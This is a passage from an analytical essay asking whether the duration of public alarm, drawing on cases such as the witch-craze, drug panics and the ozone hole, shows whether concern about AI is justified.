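It is too early to apply a five-year test to AI institutions, but their timing already matters. Peters and Hogwood noted that Downs did not say whether people realise the cost of a solution before or after the government sets up an organisation to deal with the problem. If they realise it afterwards, the organisation already has staff, a budget and clients who will defend it. The European Union's duties on the largest models were already in force when negotiators agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk uses, which had not yet begun to apply. If American attention to AI collapsed next spring, companies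 would still have to report incidents to California but would have no comparable federal duty.

### Panics that lasted

The European witch-craze of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries is the hardest case for the view that panics are short. Garland calls it a moral panic and contrasts it with a brief scare about freeway shootings in Los Angeles in the late 1980s. Historians estimate that courts executed between 40,000 and 60,000 people as witches. Priests, judges and neighbours all made accusations, and laws against witchcraft lasted for generations. The witch-craze would count as a lasting concern if measured by its floor, range of claimants and institutions.

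The other indicators would have given reason to suspect a panic. Blame fell on the supposed witches, most of them women, and the courts produced their own evidence by torturing suspects until they confessed and named others. How quickly concern faded depends on the scale of the study, since a hunt in a single town might be over within a year while another was nearly always under way somewhere in Europe.

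Panics can also come in series. Garland cites drugs and child abuse, where each episode made the next seem more significant. The floor could then rise, as it did for the hospital software, even if the danger stayed the same, because reporters and officials remember the last scare and notice similar cases sooner. To rule this out, a researcher needs a separate measure of the hazard, such as the number of patients harmed.

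The institutions an alarm leaves behind are an equally poor guide to whether it was sound. Garland thinks the American panic over drugs drove the growth of mass imprisonment. He also cites James Morone, who argued that outcries over alcohol, drugs and the sex trade built up federal powers that ordinary politics could never have produced. In Britain, a panic about satanic ritual abuse in the early 1990s seems to have been entirely delusional, yet people were still in prison because of it when Garland wrote in 2008. He warns against attributing too much to panics, since ordinary child abuse is real and would have led to new controls without one.

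A more informative test is whether an institution could discover that the alarm was wrong. A national register of missing children can show that strangers abduct very few of them, whereas a witch court that treated denial as a sign of guilt had no way to discover its mistake. Publishing every AI incident report, including the trivial ones, would help a regulator discover whether alarm about AI was mistaken.

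Counting surviving agencies can also make a lasting concern look like a passing one. Baumgartner and Jones, in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, describe how the rise and fall of issues destroys institutions as well as creating them. Congress abolished the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, after critics objected that the same body was promoting and regulating nuclear power. Someone who checked only whether the commission still existed would miss the separate safety regulator that replaced it.

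### Hazards that people forgot

Attention can also fade while a hazard grows, as it did with global warming after 1988. In that case, the growing hazard would have been visible in the evidence indicator but not in the rate at which attention decayed.

Sometimes attention fades because people have dealt with the problem. Peters and Hogwood call this "problem exhaustion" and give the example of defence organisations that were no longer needed after the Second World War. Coverage of the ozone hole also fell after governments agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible. A graph of newspaper coverage would look much the same for a solved problem, a neglected one and a false alarm.

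Peters and Hogwood also point out that the war itself could not fade from public attention as Downs's cycle predicts. People whose sons are fighting do not need newspapers to remind them. If AI took away millions of jobs, concern about it would probably last for the same reason, even if reporters lost interest. Concern about losing control of advanced AI is more likely to follow Downs's cycle, because people may notice nothing in their own lives until it happens.

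### What duration can prove

Lasting concern may be sustained by a continuing danger, but also by a campaign group that needs donations, a story that sells newspapers, or a dispute that nobody can settle. All the indicators except evidence describe how people behave, so they can help show what kind of concern it is and how persistent, but they give much weaker evidence of whether it is correct.

An alarm's persistence is weak evidence that the hazard is real, and how weak depends on how often true and false alarms last. Suppose that 50 of 100 alarms concern a real hazard, and that 30 of these true alarms and 20 of the false ones are still going after ten years. Learning that an alarm has lasted then raises the chance that it is true from 50 to 60 per cent. Now suppose that, in half of those 30 cases, governments remove the hazard within the ten years and people stop worrying. That leaves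 15 true alarms and 20 false ones, so an alarm that has lasted is slightly more likely to be false than true.
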